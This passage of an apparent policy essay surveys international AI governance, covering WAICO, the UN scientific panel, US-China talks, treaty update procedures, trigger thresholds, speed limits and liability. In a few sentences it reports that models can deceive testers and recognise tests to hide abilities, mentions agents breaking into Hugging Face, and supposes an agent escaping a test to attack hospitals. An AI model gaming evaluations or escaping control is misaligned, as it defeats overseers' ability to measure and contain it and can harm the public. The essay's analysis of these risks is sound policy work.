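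China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first to ratify it and that work to set up the organisation was continuing, Xinhua's Chinese service reported. The agreement took effect on 26 November, according to Klerk, a Russian business site. Russia's own acceptance took effect the same day, so other signatories may not be bound yet. The organisation has nevertheless held its first summit in Beijing.

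The WAICO study made three predictions that can now be checked. It predicted that the members would mostly be developing countries missing from Western-led bodies, which was largely right. Twelve of the founders are in Asia and ten in Africa, and the others include Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Serbia, Belarus and Russia, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The study also predicted no political test for entry, and the agreement is open to all states. Finally, it predicted little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, a group founded mostly by advanced economies. Brazil and Serbia belong to both, but they are a small part of the membership.

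The most detailed account of the agreement is an article in the newspaper Kommersant by Anna Sytnik (2026), a member of the BRICS–Russia Expert Council. According to Sytnik, each member has one vote in a governing council, which seeks consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority. With 38 members, 26 votes would be enough, so unlike in the Biological Weapons Convention, one objector could not block a decision.

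Other parts of the agreement are weaker. It covers only civilian AI. Members settle disputes by consultation, with no compulsory arbitration. WAICO intends to help coordinate technical standards, but it has no permanent independent body of scientists. Besides yearly dues, it may accept money from governments, companies and individuals if the council approves. Sytnik found no cap on one donor's share, no compulsory public register of donations and no separate procedure for conflicts of interest. A member that provided most of the money could therefore have much more influence than its single vote gives it.

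The restriction to civilian AI already matters, because members are raising military concerns in an organisation that has no mandate to deal with them. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that an Iranian official at the Beijing summit urged governments to treat the military use of AI with the utmost seriousness.

Sytnik argues that countries have a reason to join WAICO because the UN gives 193 states a place to agree on principles but does not provide chips, cloud computing or access to models. China has promised developing countries 5,000 training places and will give 30 countries a weather warning system, while the Western-led bodies have mostly offered poorer countries rules and little else. China's offers don't reduce the risk of losing control of an AI system, but they may give WAICO's members a reason to stay when it does discuss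 safety.

No G7 or EU country has joined WAICO, and four of the eleven BRICS members, including India, have also stayed out. Kazakhstan joined both WAICO and Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI and chip supply chains. Sytnik says Washington has drafted a warning that states that join the competing Chinese system could be expelled from the American one. If Washington carries out this threat, countries will have to choose one group, and the people best placed to carry proposals between the two will lose that position.

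### The UN's scientific panel and its Dialogue

In Resolution 79/325, adopted on 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives governments a place to discuss it. The panel's role is scientific rather than regulatory (UN News, 2026), and it can only write reports. UN Secretary-General António Guterres therefore expected a great deal of it when he said at the New Delhi summit that it would make human control of AI "a technical reality" (SpaceDaily).

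The UN's AI panel has 40 members, who come from every region and serve as individuals, not as representatives of governments. Two are from the United States and two from China, although the United States objected when the General Assembly appointed the panel. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair it. The panel's task is to document where scientists agree and disagree, inform policymakers without telling them what to do, and keep updating its findings. It is modeled on the UN's climate panel, but its members write in their own names, and the UN does not adopt the text as its view.

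The panel published its first findings on 1 July 2026 in the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). It warns that the gap between what AI can do and how well people manage its risks may lead to catastrophic outcomes. It also says there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes don't. The members came from countries with very different interests and had to reach broad agreement, though no member had to endorse every sentence. This makes the warning a stronger signal than the same warning from a few worried specialists.

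Much of the report explains why nobody can measure the danger well:

- Developers know far more about their models than anyone outside, largely design the safety tests themselves, and mostly choose which results governments see.
- A model may have memorised the answers to a public test during training, so a high score can mean little.
- Leading models now get nearly everything right on many tests, which therefore cannot distinguish a very capable model from a better one.
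- Models can deceive their testers and can sometimes tell that they are being tested, so a model might hide a dangerous ability.
- Agents work for long periods with tools and with one another, and test methods for this are immature.

The first of these problems is about power, and governments could solve it by giving outside testers a legal right to examine models, as the panel implies when it compares AI with medicines and aircraft. The other problems are technical, and for these the panel describes work in progress, such as harder tests that researchers keep private, methods for reading a model's internal activity, and monitoring after release. Reading internal activity requires access to the model itself, so outside testers would need the legal right to use those methods too.

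The panel finds that some countries' AI laws contradict one another and that there are no comparable standards for evaluation. Dozens of governance instruments exist, but their practical effect is rarely measured. The report cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. It adds that fragmentation is not inevitable and that governments still have time to agree on shared standards of evidence.

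The figures on the concentration of AI development may matter most for deciding who has to take part in governing it. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%. Of 107 notable models that year, American institutions produced 59, Chinese institutions 35 and everyone else 13. Private firms produced 91% of the models.

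An agreement between the United States and China alone would therefore cover 90% of this computing power, whereas a WAICO rule that every country except the United States obeyed would cover 25%. These shares are approximate, and they reflect where the machines are rather than who owns or rents them. They also exclude clusters that governments or companies have kept secret.

An agreement between the two countries with the most computing could buy time to bring in the others, but it would not work for long without them. The other countries together have only 10% of the computing, and the United States has 7.5 times as much as they do. But if the amount needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, within two years those countries together would have enough to match what American computing can do now, even if they built nothing more.

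The panel presented its report at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and will publish its first full report in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). The Dialogue will then meet in New York, according to a UN statement reproduced by Longterm Wiki. A yearly cycle is fast by UN standards but slow compared with the pace of AI development. By the panel's figures, the length of some software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months, so it would grow between three and eight times between yearly reports. The panel can also issue short briefs on particular developments, which may be more useful to governments than the main report.

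### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China and the United States have treated WAICO partly as one more thing to bargain over. China's ambassador invited the United States to join it shortly before the November 2026 APEC summit in Shenzhen, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*.

*Waico*, an opinion article in The Business Times, dates the announcement of a separate US-China dialogue on AI to 26 September. Axios reported that the American side had also announced a channel for AI incidents. That channel could be valuable even if the countries never agree on anything else, though it would not limit what either side builds. Suppose an autonomous agent escapes from a company's test in one country and starts breaking into hospital computer systems in the other. Officials there would have to decide quickly whether they were under attack, and a phone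 call might prevent them from retaliating. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline for a similar reason in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis.

The results of the Shenzhen meeting are harder to establish because most of what we know comes from the participants. President Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. The Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that this agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks (2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

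These statements also differ in meaning. An officer who approves 500 targets in an eight-hour shift has less than a minute for each. That officer is involved in the decisions, but few people would say the officer controls them. Negotiators would have to settle such differences in a written text, and until they do, each government can say later that it meant something else.

The United States and China have put a narrower promise in writing before. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement with no inspections, but it is better evidence of agreement than the reports from Shenzhen because both governments published it in nearly the same words.

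### A stronger network or a central agency

In spring 2023, OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which recounts this, predicted, correctly so far, that the world would instead get a less elegant set of institutions covering several functions.

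Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) see a promising foundation in the existing bodies, but also three obstacles to serious cooperation: AI is central to competition between states, many international institutions work badly, and governments disagree about priorities. Given these constraints, they consider it most realistic and desirable to strengthen the existing weak regime complex by improving its coordination and capacity.

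Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* is firmer, calling attempts to consolidate AI governance premature and ill-suited to the problem. It argues that the technology is changing too quickly, and in too many directions, for any one body to have the necessary knowledge. Brookings' follow-up, *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*, describes how separate rules can be compatible without being identical. For instance, a company that reports on its risks under the G7's voluntary Hiroshima process might use that work to meet transparency duties under the EU AI Act.

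Connecting two reporting systems would save companies money and give regulators comparable information, but it would not create a power to stop a release if neither system had one. The case for a network of international bodies is strongest for ordinary problems, where most states want roughly the same thing and benefit from trying different approaches. When rival states are racing each other, more coordination among bodies that neither has to obey will change little.

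Supporters of a central agency can answer that only a body with inspectors could give each side confidence that the other had stopped. They are right that inspection is needed, but the nuclear precedent is less encouraging than it sounds, because the IAEA's inspections did not limit the arsenals of the leading powers. An AI agency would have to inspect the two leading powers in AI.

The delay in setting up an AI agency would also be a problem. More than eight years passed between President Eisenhower's proposal of the IAEA and the agency's first inspection. If an AI agency took as long, counting from the OpenAI founders' proposal, it would make its first inspection in 2031 or 2032.

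Roberts and colleagues seem right about what governments will accept now, but what governments accept may still be insufficient. Rivalry between the United States and China impedes a central agency, but it also limits what a stronger network could achieve on catastrophic risk. The choice of structure therefore matters less than whether those two countries would allow inspections. Without their consent, a large new organisation would have nothing to inspect. If they did consent, they could start with a small inspection agreement between themselves, which other countries could join later.

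### Biology and AI compared

The six questions asked about biological weapons and pandemics give quite different answers for AI.

| Question | Biology | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Does a mandate cover the catastrophic case? | Yes, a treaty bans biological weapons | No binding rule; summit declarations and the UN panel discuss it |
| Are the actors that matter bound? | 189 states, including all the major powers | No; the United States and China meet at the UN and at summits, but share no binding agreement on it |
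| Can anyone check compliance? | Not before an attack | No, and there is no obligation to check |
| Is there a standing science review? | Not for weapons, though members are close to one | Yes, since 2025 |
| Are staff and money adequate? | No, four staff for the weapons treaty | Mostly no; the largest testing budgets are national |
| Can rules change quickly? | Slowly for weapons, faster for health | Soft law can, but it binds nobody |

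Governments have moved faster to set up scientific advice on AI than on biological weapons. They created a permanent scientific panel on AI within three years of ChatGPT's release, while members of the Biological Weapons Convention are still negotiating one after half a century. The panel may duplicate some of the work of the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, since Bengio chairs both. Funding two reports is worthwhile when they reach the same conclusion independently, but sharing a chair and many of the same sources makes these two less independent than they appear.

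International law is much more developed for biological weapons than for AI. A government that builds a weapon from a virus clearly breaks a treaty, even if nobody can prove it did so. A state that trained a model it could not control, or used one to take over another country's power grid, might break general rules against attacking other states, but it would break no agreement about AI, which makes it hard for rivals to accuse it of cheating.

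The Soviet biological weapons programme is a reason not to model an AI ban too closely on the 1972 ban. That ban had no inspections, so it constrained the countries that complied and helped the Soviet Union hide its violations. The risk could be greater with AI, because a country that secretly continued to develop it might also gain an economic and military lead, whereas a secret stockpile of anthrax did not make the Soviet Union better at producing anything else.

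AI may at least be easier to inspect than biology. The earlier estimate for biology was that a country with 10,000 relevant sites would need 1,000 inspectors to visit each once a year. At the same rate, the world's 500 largest known AI clusters would need 50 inspectors for yearly visits, or 600 for monthly ones. Large clusters use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide, and the supply of advanced chips depends on very few companies. The UN panel names three steps in the supply chain where a single company has at least 80% of the world market: making the machines that print the most advanced chips, manufacturing those chips, and designing AI chips.

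An inspector could not learn what chips were being used for just by counting them. The same cluster can train a dangerous model one month and run a customer service chatbot the next, much as a fermentation tank can be used to make a vaccine or a weapon. The inspector would also need the developer's records of which models it had trained and how they had performed in tests. Those records contain highly valuable commercial secrets, and the United States objected to biological weapons inspections in 2001 partly because it feared exposing such secrets.

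## Choosing rules that can act before the harm

Inspectors need a rule to check compliance against. For a technology that could cause a catastrophe, lawmakers have to write that rule while the harm is still only predicted, then keep it useful as the technology changes. They can choose among several designs, each of which addresses only some causes of delay.

| Design | Cause of delay it addresses | What it needs | How it fails |
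|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty that members can update without ratifying it again | Slow procedure | A treaty already in force, and agreement on its aim | Members use the procedure only after a disaster |
| Duty that starts at a measured threshold | Missing knowledge, inattention | A measure that tracks the danger | Companies game the measure, or it goes out of date |
| Limit on pace | Missing knowledge, and rivalry if all rivals accept the limit | Useful work to do in the extra time | The time goes to waste, or a rival outside the limit takes the lead |
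| Soft law | Slow procedure | Willing participants | The most reckless ignore it |
| Liability | Weak incentives | A survivor who can sue and a defendant who can pay | The damage exceeds everything the defendant owns |
| Sunset clause | Fear of locking in a bad rule | A legislature that reviews the rule in time | Legislators renew it without looking, or let a good rule lapse |

Regulators' dependence on companies for information can weaken every design in the table.

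### Treaties that members can update

The Montreal Protocol took a long time to arrive, but its members then improved it quickly.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1974 | The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warn that CFCs, used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer |
| 1978 | The United States bans CFCs in most spray cans |
| March 1985 | Governments adopt a framework convention that sets no limits on CFCs |
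| May 1985 | British scientists report a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica |
| September 1987 | Governments adopt the Montreal Protocol |
| 1 January 1989 | The protocol takes effect |

A binding international limit on CFCs came fourteen and a half years after the first warning. The Montreal Protocol only required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, which scientists soon considered too little.

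But its negotiators had made the limits easy to tighten. Members can adopt stricter limits on a chemical the protocol already covers by making an adjustment. They first try to reach consensus, and if that fails, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes a majority of both the developing and the developed countries. The new limit binds every member six months after formal notice, and no parliament has to ratify it. Members have not needed the vote so far, but a country that knows the others can outvote it has less reason to hold out.

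In June 1990 members replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and the change took effect nine months later. In 1992 they brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996. Adding a new chemical is slower because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Members agreed in 2016 to add hydrofluorocarbons, but the United States did not ratify that amendment until 2022.

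The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar shortcut for updating its lists of chemicals. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed in secret. The poison later killed a local woman, Dawn Sturgess. Using any toxic chemical as a weapon already violated the treaty, but Novichoks were not on the lists of chemicals that members must declare and inspectors check.

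A change to the lists passes if the treaty's executive council recommends it and no member objects within 90 days. Otherwise, the full conference of members decides. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two groups of Novichok agents in October 2018, and Russia followed with its own proposal. The conference adopted both by consensus in November 2019, and they took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. These were the first changes to the lists since the treaty came into force in 1997.

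That was quick for a treaty, but it was still a reaction to harm. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked on the Soviet programme, published the structures of several Novichoks in 2008, and members could have used the same procedure at any time in the next ten years. The new list also left out a related agent, which someone used to poison the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in August 2020.

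Both treaties had advantages that an AI agreement may lack. Their members had already accepted the aim and joined, so a later vote only had to settle details. A chemist can identify a CFC or a nerve agent in a sample, whereas the danger of an AI model can change when somebody gives it better tools. Manufacturers could sell substitutes for CFCs, and few governments still saw much use for nerve agents. AI developers expect enormous profits from the capabilities that worry regulators, and no safer product has the same abilities.

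An AI treaty could copy the Montreal Protocol's procedure by putting its technical limits in an annex that members can tighten by vote. The United States and China would probably not agree to let other countries outvote them on limits to their own models. They might accept a procedure that requires consent from both but no new ratification, which would still save years.

### Rules with triggers

A trigger rule sets a duty in advance and brings it into force when a measurement crosses a threshold. Officials find it harder to put off a painful decision when it is already written into law. American banking law has worked this way since 1991. As a bank's capital falls below successive thresholds, regulators must impose tighter restrictions, and at the lowest level they normally have to take over the bank within 90 days. Congress wrote the rule because regulators in the 1980s had kept giving failing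 banks more time.

For AI, *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* (2025) recommends thresholds that trigger a regulatory response early enough to be useful. Developers have written most of the detailed thresholds so far. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry association, describes how companies specify dangerous capabilities in advance and link test results to decisions about development or release. In the most realistic tests, the company simulates much of an attack. For a biological weapon, it might ask novices to carry out a harmless version of the main steps, give only some of them access to the model, and measure how much the model raises their success rate. Such a test measures the danger more directly than the amount of training computation does, but it is slower and costs more.

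A company that sets its own safety threshold also decides whether it has crossed it. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research by AI. In November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought this meant Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Anthropic had removed some key evidence from the public version of the report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes its co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He promised the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

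McCandlish's reasons are plausible, but outsiders cannot tell whether the duty should have started. A law could avoid this by giving the decision to a regulator with access to the full evidence. A conflict of interest can also arise when a developer pays its own evaluator. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* says Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. Funding evaluations through a levy on all developers, and having the regulator choose the evaluators, would remove most of that conflict.

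Companies have gamed measurements before. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and turned up the pollution controls. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers caught the company by measuring emissions during ordinary driving. AI models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, so monitoring them after release could similarly reveal behaviour that the tests missed.

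A measure can also miss the danger without any cheating. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its official capital ratio still looked healthy because it left out most of the losses on the bank's bonds. Similarly, companies justify releasing an AI model partly by showing that it scores below a dangerous level, but many tests are now too easy to rule out dangerous abilities. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests measuring models on previously unsolved problems instead. A law could also put the burden of proof on developers, so that its duties apply unless a valid test shows the model is below the threshold. This would cover some harmless models, but it would give companies a reason to pay for better tests.

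The threshold has to leave room for delay. Suppose a capability doubles every four months, officials test it every six months, and the resulting duty takes another six months to have an effect. The capability could double three times in that year, so the threshold would have to be one-eighth of the dangerous level. A threshold that low will produce false alarms, so the first duty should be light, such as extra testing, and a ban on release should apply only at a higher threshold.

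### When slowing down is worth it

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed slowing frontier AI so that safety work could catch up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, common standards among companies in democracies, and coordination between governments. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On 30 November he added an outline for legislation, including a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

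Whether a delay is worth its cost depends on what people can do with the time. Suppose a technology would bring $10 billion a year in benefits for the next ten years if it is safe, but has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, it brings no benefit, and adopting it causes $200 billion of irreversible damage.

| Choice | Expected value in $ billion |
|---|---|
| Adopt now | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70 |
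| Wait a year, learn whether it is dangerous, then decide | 0.9 × 90 = 81 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then adopt | 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 200 = 61 |
| Adopt now, when people could undo all but $20 billion of the damage | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 20 = 88 |

Waiting is the best choice only if people learn something from it and the damage would be hard to reverse. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) studies the case where people discover harms mainly by using AI. People then learn little by waiting, so faster adoption is generally better, especially if they can reverse it. This is a good argument for trying out AI in hiring or customer service, where a company can switch the software off, but it doesn't apply to a catastrophe that nobody survives.

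Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that learning comes with time. In their model, many industries use an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster.

1. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If so, it damages every industry that has adopted it, and some of them cannot switch back. The damage grows with the power of the technology.
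2. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. In their example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, the 20% falls to about 8% after 20 uneventful years and 3% after 40.
3. An industry should switch when its yearly gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with a harmful technology. The least dangerous industries therefore switch first.
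4. Companies ignore some of the damage they would do to others, so they switch too early. A tax equal to the expected damage they ignore would correct this. If officials cannot set a tax for each industry, they can keep the technology out of the most dangerous ones until the risk has fallen.

When the new technology raises economic growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, the best adoption path takes about 40 years to reach every industry. When it raises growth to 3.8%, the best path takes almost 60 years. Full adoption takes longer partly because the possible damage also grows faster, and partly because a short delay loses only a small share of the benefits if they will keep growing quickly for a very long time. By the model's formula, the first industries would adopt the faster technology sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, but the most dangerous ones would wait longer.

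These figures assume that the damage is one to five times an industry's output and that half of the industries cannot switch back. If the damage is smaller than the output, faster progress justifies faster adoption. The model also assumes that people learn at the same speed however few industries use the technology. It covers only adoption, so it is of little use for assessing an accident inside the laboratory that develops the technology.

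A regulator may not know what a company has learned about its own product. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for learning both from use and from the passage of time, and find that the rule with the best worst-case result is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator caps the technology's expansion at the pace it would choose itself, given what it knows, and revises the cap as evidence arrives. The company may go slower without a penalty.

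This works because, in the model, the company knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks. If such a company slows down by choice, it has probably seen something worrying. Suppose the limit allows a chatbot 100 million users this year. A company that wants 200 million would have to stop at 100 million. But if the company's private tests persuade it to stop at 60 million, a rule that rewarded it for reaching 100 million would waste that knowledge.

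The speed limit is also the only rule with this guarantee that a regulator would have no reason to abandon later, at least when the technology has a finite number of levels, so it doesn't depend on a promise the next government might break. But the model assumes that the regulator can measure the scale of the technology, enforce the limit and act in the public's interest. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limit. In June 2026, the month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they also wrote that the 2023 call for a pause on large AI experiments looked premature because more powerful systems had not done significant harm.

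Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, looks at two promises that supporters of slowing AI tend to make together. The first is to keep the monthly risk of losing control of AI below a ceiling. The second is to delay no stage of development by more than a year, so that a rival cannot take the lead. Whether a regulator can keep both promises depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk.

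1. In Gan's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows if nobody did any safety research.
2. Researchers would have to halve that danger about 5.8 times, since 2^5.8 is roughly 57.
3. With all of a company's computing devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes about 17 months.
4. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows 12 more, which makes 30.

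If safety research is less than about 57% (17/30) as productive as the scenario assumes, no rule can fulfill both promises.

One plan is sure to work if safety research is at least 69% as productive as the scenario assumes. The company spends a year on safety research alone, then develops its models on the original schedule, a year late. Because its computing has quadrupled during that year, it needs only an eighth of its chips for development and can use the rest for safety. At 69% productivity, the plan lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8%, from 75% in the full-speed scenario. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of five years of service. If safety research is fully as productive as assumed, they lose only 4.1% under another version of the plan.

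Unlike a ceiling on danger, which can cause a delay of any length, rules that set minimum shares of computing for safety and customers fix the length of the delay and let the level of danger vary. If safety research achieves nothing, these rules raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points because dangerous models stay in use for longer.

These figures mostly come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. The 75% is far above the medians of 5% to 10% that Gan cites from surveys of AI researchers. The model also assumes that companies obey and that outsiders can measure the monthly danger, which they currently cannot. Still, it offers a rough check on Amodei's proposed wait. In Gan's scenario, three months of safety research at the usual level would reduce later danger by about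 23%, and putting all of the company's computing into safety would cut it by about half.

Regulators could at least require companies to report how much safety research they do. Anthropic calculated that 6% of its research computing went to safety in one week of July 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). The corresponding share in Gan's scenario is about 9%. A company that slowed down without raising that share would use little of the extra time for safety research.

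### Soft law, liability and sunset clauses

Companies can agree on soft law within days. Amodei published his proposal on 12 September 2026, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX supported it the same day, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight. But soft law cannot restrain a company that refuses to join or later changes its mind. The firm also warns that an agreement between competitors to slow down could violate American antitrust law, which forbids them to restrict output together. It says existing exemptions offer only partial protection. Companies can share safety methods fairly easily, but they would probably need the government's help to agree on how fast to develop AI.

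Liability needs no new statute, and it makes companies pay for damage they would otherwise ignore. The tax in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is meant to solve the same problem. But a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $1 billion, so it would refuse to spend $2 billion on a precaution that removed the risk.

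Compulsory insurance only partly closes this gap. American nuclear operators must carry insurance and pay into a shared fund, and the law caps their total liability at roughly $16 billion per accident. The Japanese government puts the cost of the Fukushima accident at about ten times that. Fear of lawsuits can also stop useful work. Gans cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability.

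A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. This can make an early rule easier to pass, because opponents know that a mistaken rule will not last forever. But it does not ensure that legislators will review the rule carefully or on time. The US programme that set security standards for more than 3,000 high-risk chemical plants lapsed in July 2023 because the Senate did not extend it, and federal inspections stopped. A rule meant to prevent a catastrophe would be safer if it required a public review on a fixed date but stayed in force until legislators voted to end it.

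### Objections to acting early

The American policy analyst Adam Thierer argues in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and governments should deal with problems as they appear. Early rules stop good uses along with bad ones, and nobody notices the loss when, for example, a medicine is never invented. The loss can be very large. If AI could raise growth from 2% to 3.8% a year without any disaster, people would be about twice as rich after 40 years as they would be otherwise. The most careful path in Acemoglu and Lensman's example would give up much of that gain.

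Early rules can also outlast their purpose, because officials and large companies come to depend on them. Like Dickinson, writers in Lawfare and The American Conservative worry that legal definitions of AI will go out of date and that the rules will protect established companies, such as Anthropic, from new competitors.

The best reply to Thierer is that his approach relies on people being able to correct mistakes. He accepts this limit and allows some precaution where the harm would be immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, so the disagreement is mainly about which technologies belong in that group. Trigger rules also address much of his concern, because they impose little burden until there is evidence of danger. A high threshold spares small companies, which rarely build the most capable models. His objection remains strong against rules that cover every use of AI, as Europe's experience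 with its high-risk rules suggests.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should put resilience ahead of restrictions on who can build powerful AI. Their main claim, as summarised in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, is that AI will change the world gradually, over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations take time to adopt it. This would leave time to adapt. They argue that trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands is impractical, concentrates power and creates single points of failure. They would rather strengthen defences against attacks, such as computer security and checks on DNA orders, which help whether or not the attacker uses AI and remain useful if the forecasts of catastrophe are wrong.

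This is probably the most practical of the objections, and governments should do much of what it recommends. But slow adoption does not protect against a single attacker, who needs access to only one capable model, or against a laboratory accident, which can happen without any adoption. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed also suggests the time for building defences is shrinking. Prevention and resilience work well together. If prevention stops half of all attacks and better defences halve the damage from the rest, the expected damage falls by three-quarters. Resilience is a weak substitute for prevention only where no defence is likely to work in time, as with a mirror bacterium that has already spread through the soil.

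In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp object that governments use threats to take emergency powers and then keep them, which they call a "stomp reflex". Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and it became part of the basis for mass surveillance. Nuclear weapons left one person, the American president, able to order an attack that could kill millions. The threat of human extinction would give governments an even stronger excuse to take such powers. Cremer and Kemp cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's discussion of a world in which everyone wears a tracking device with cameras and microphones to stop anyone from building a weapon of mass destruction. They doubt that such surveillance would work, partly because the people most able to build these weapons often control it. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which governments that used more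 emergency provisions had more deaths, after allowing for the severity of the disaster.

Sunset clauses are a less reliable way to end temporary powers than they look. Several of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress kept renewing them until 2020.

However, Cremer and Kemp do not oppose acting early. They criticise other researchers for dismissing bans and moratoriums on dangerous technologies, and they want the public to help choose which risks to accept. Before a disaster, a legislature can debate a rule openly, limit it to the few companies or laboratories that could cause the harm, and let courts review each order. After a disaster, frightened legislators are more likely to give the executive whatever it asks for, as they did in 2001.
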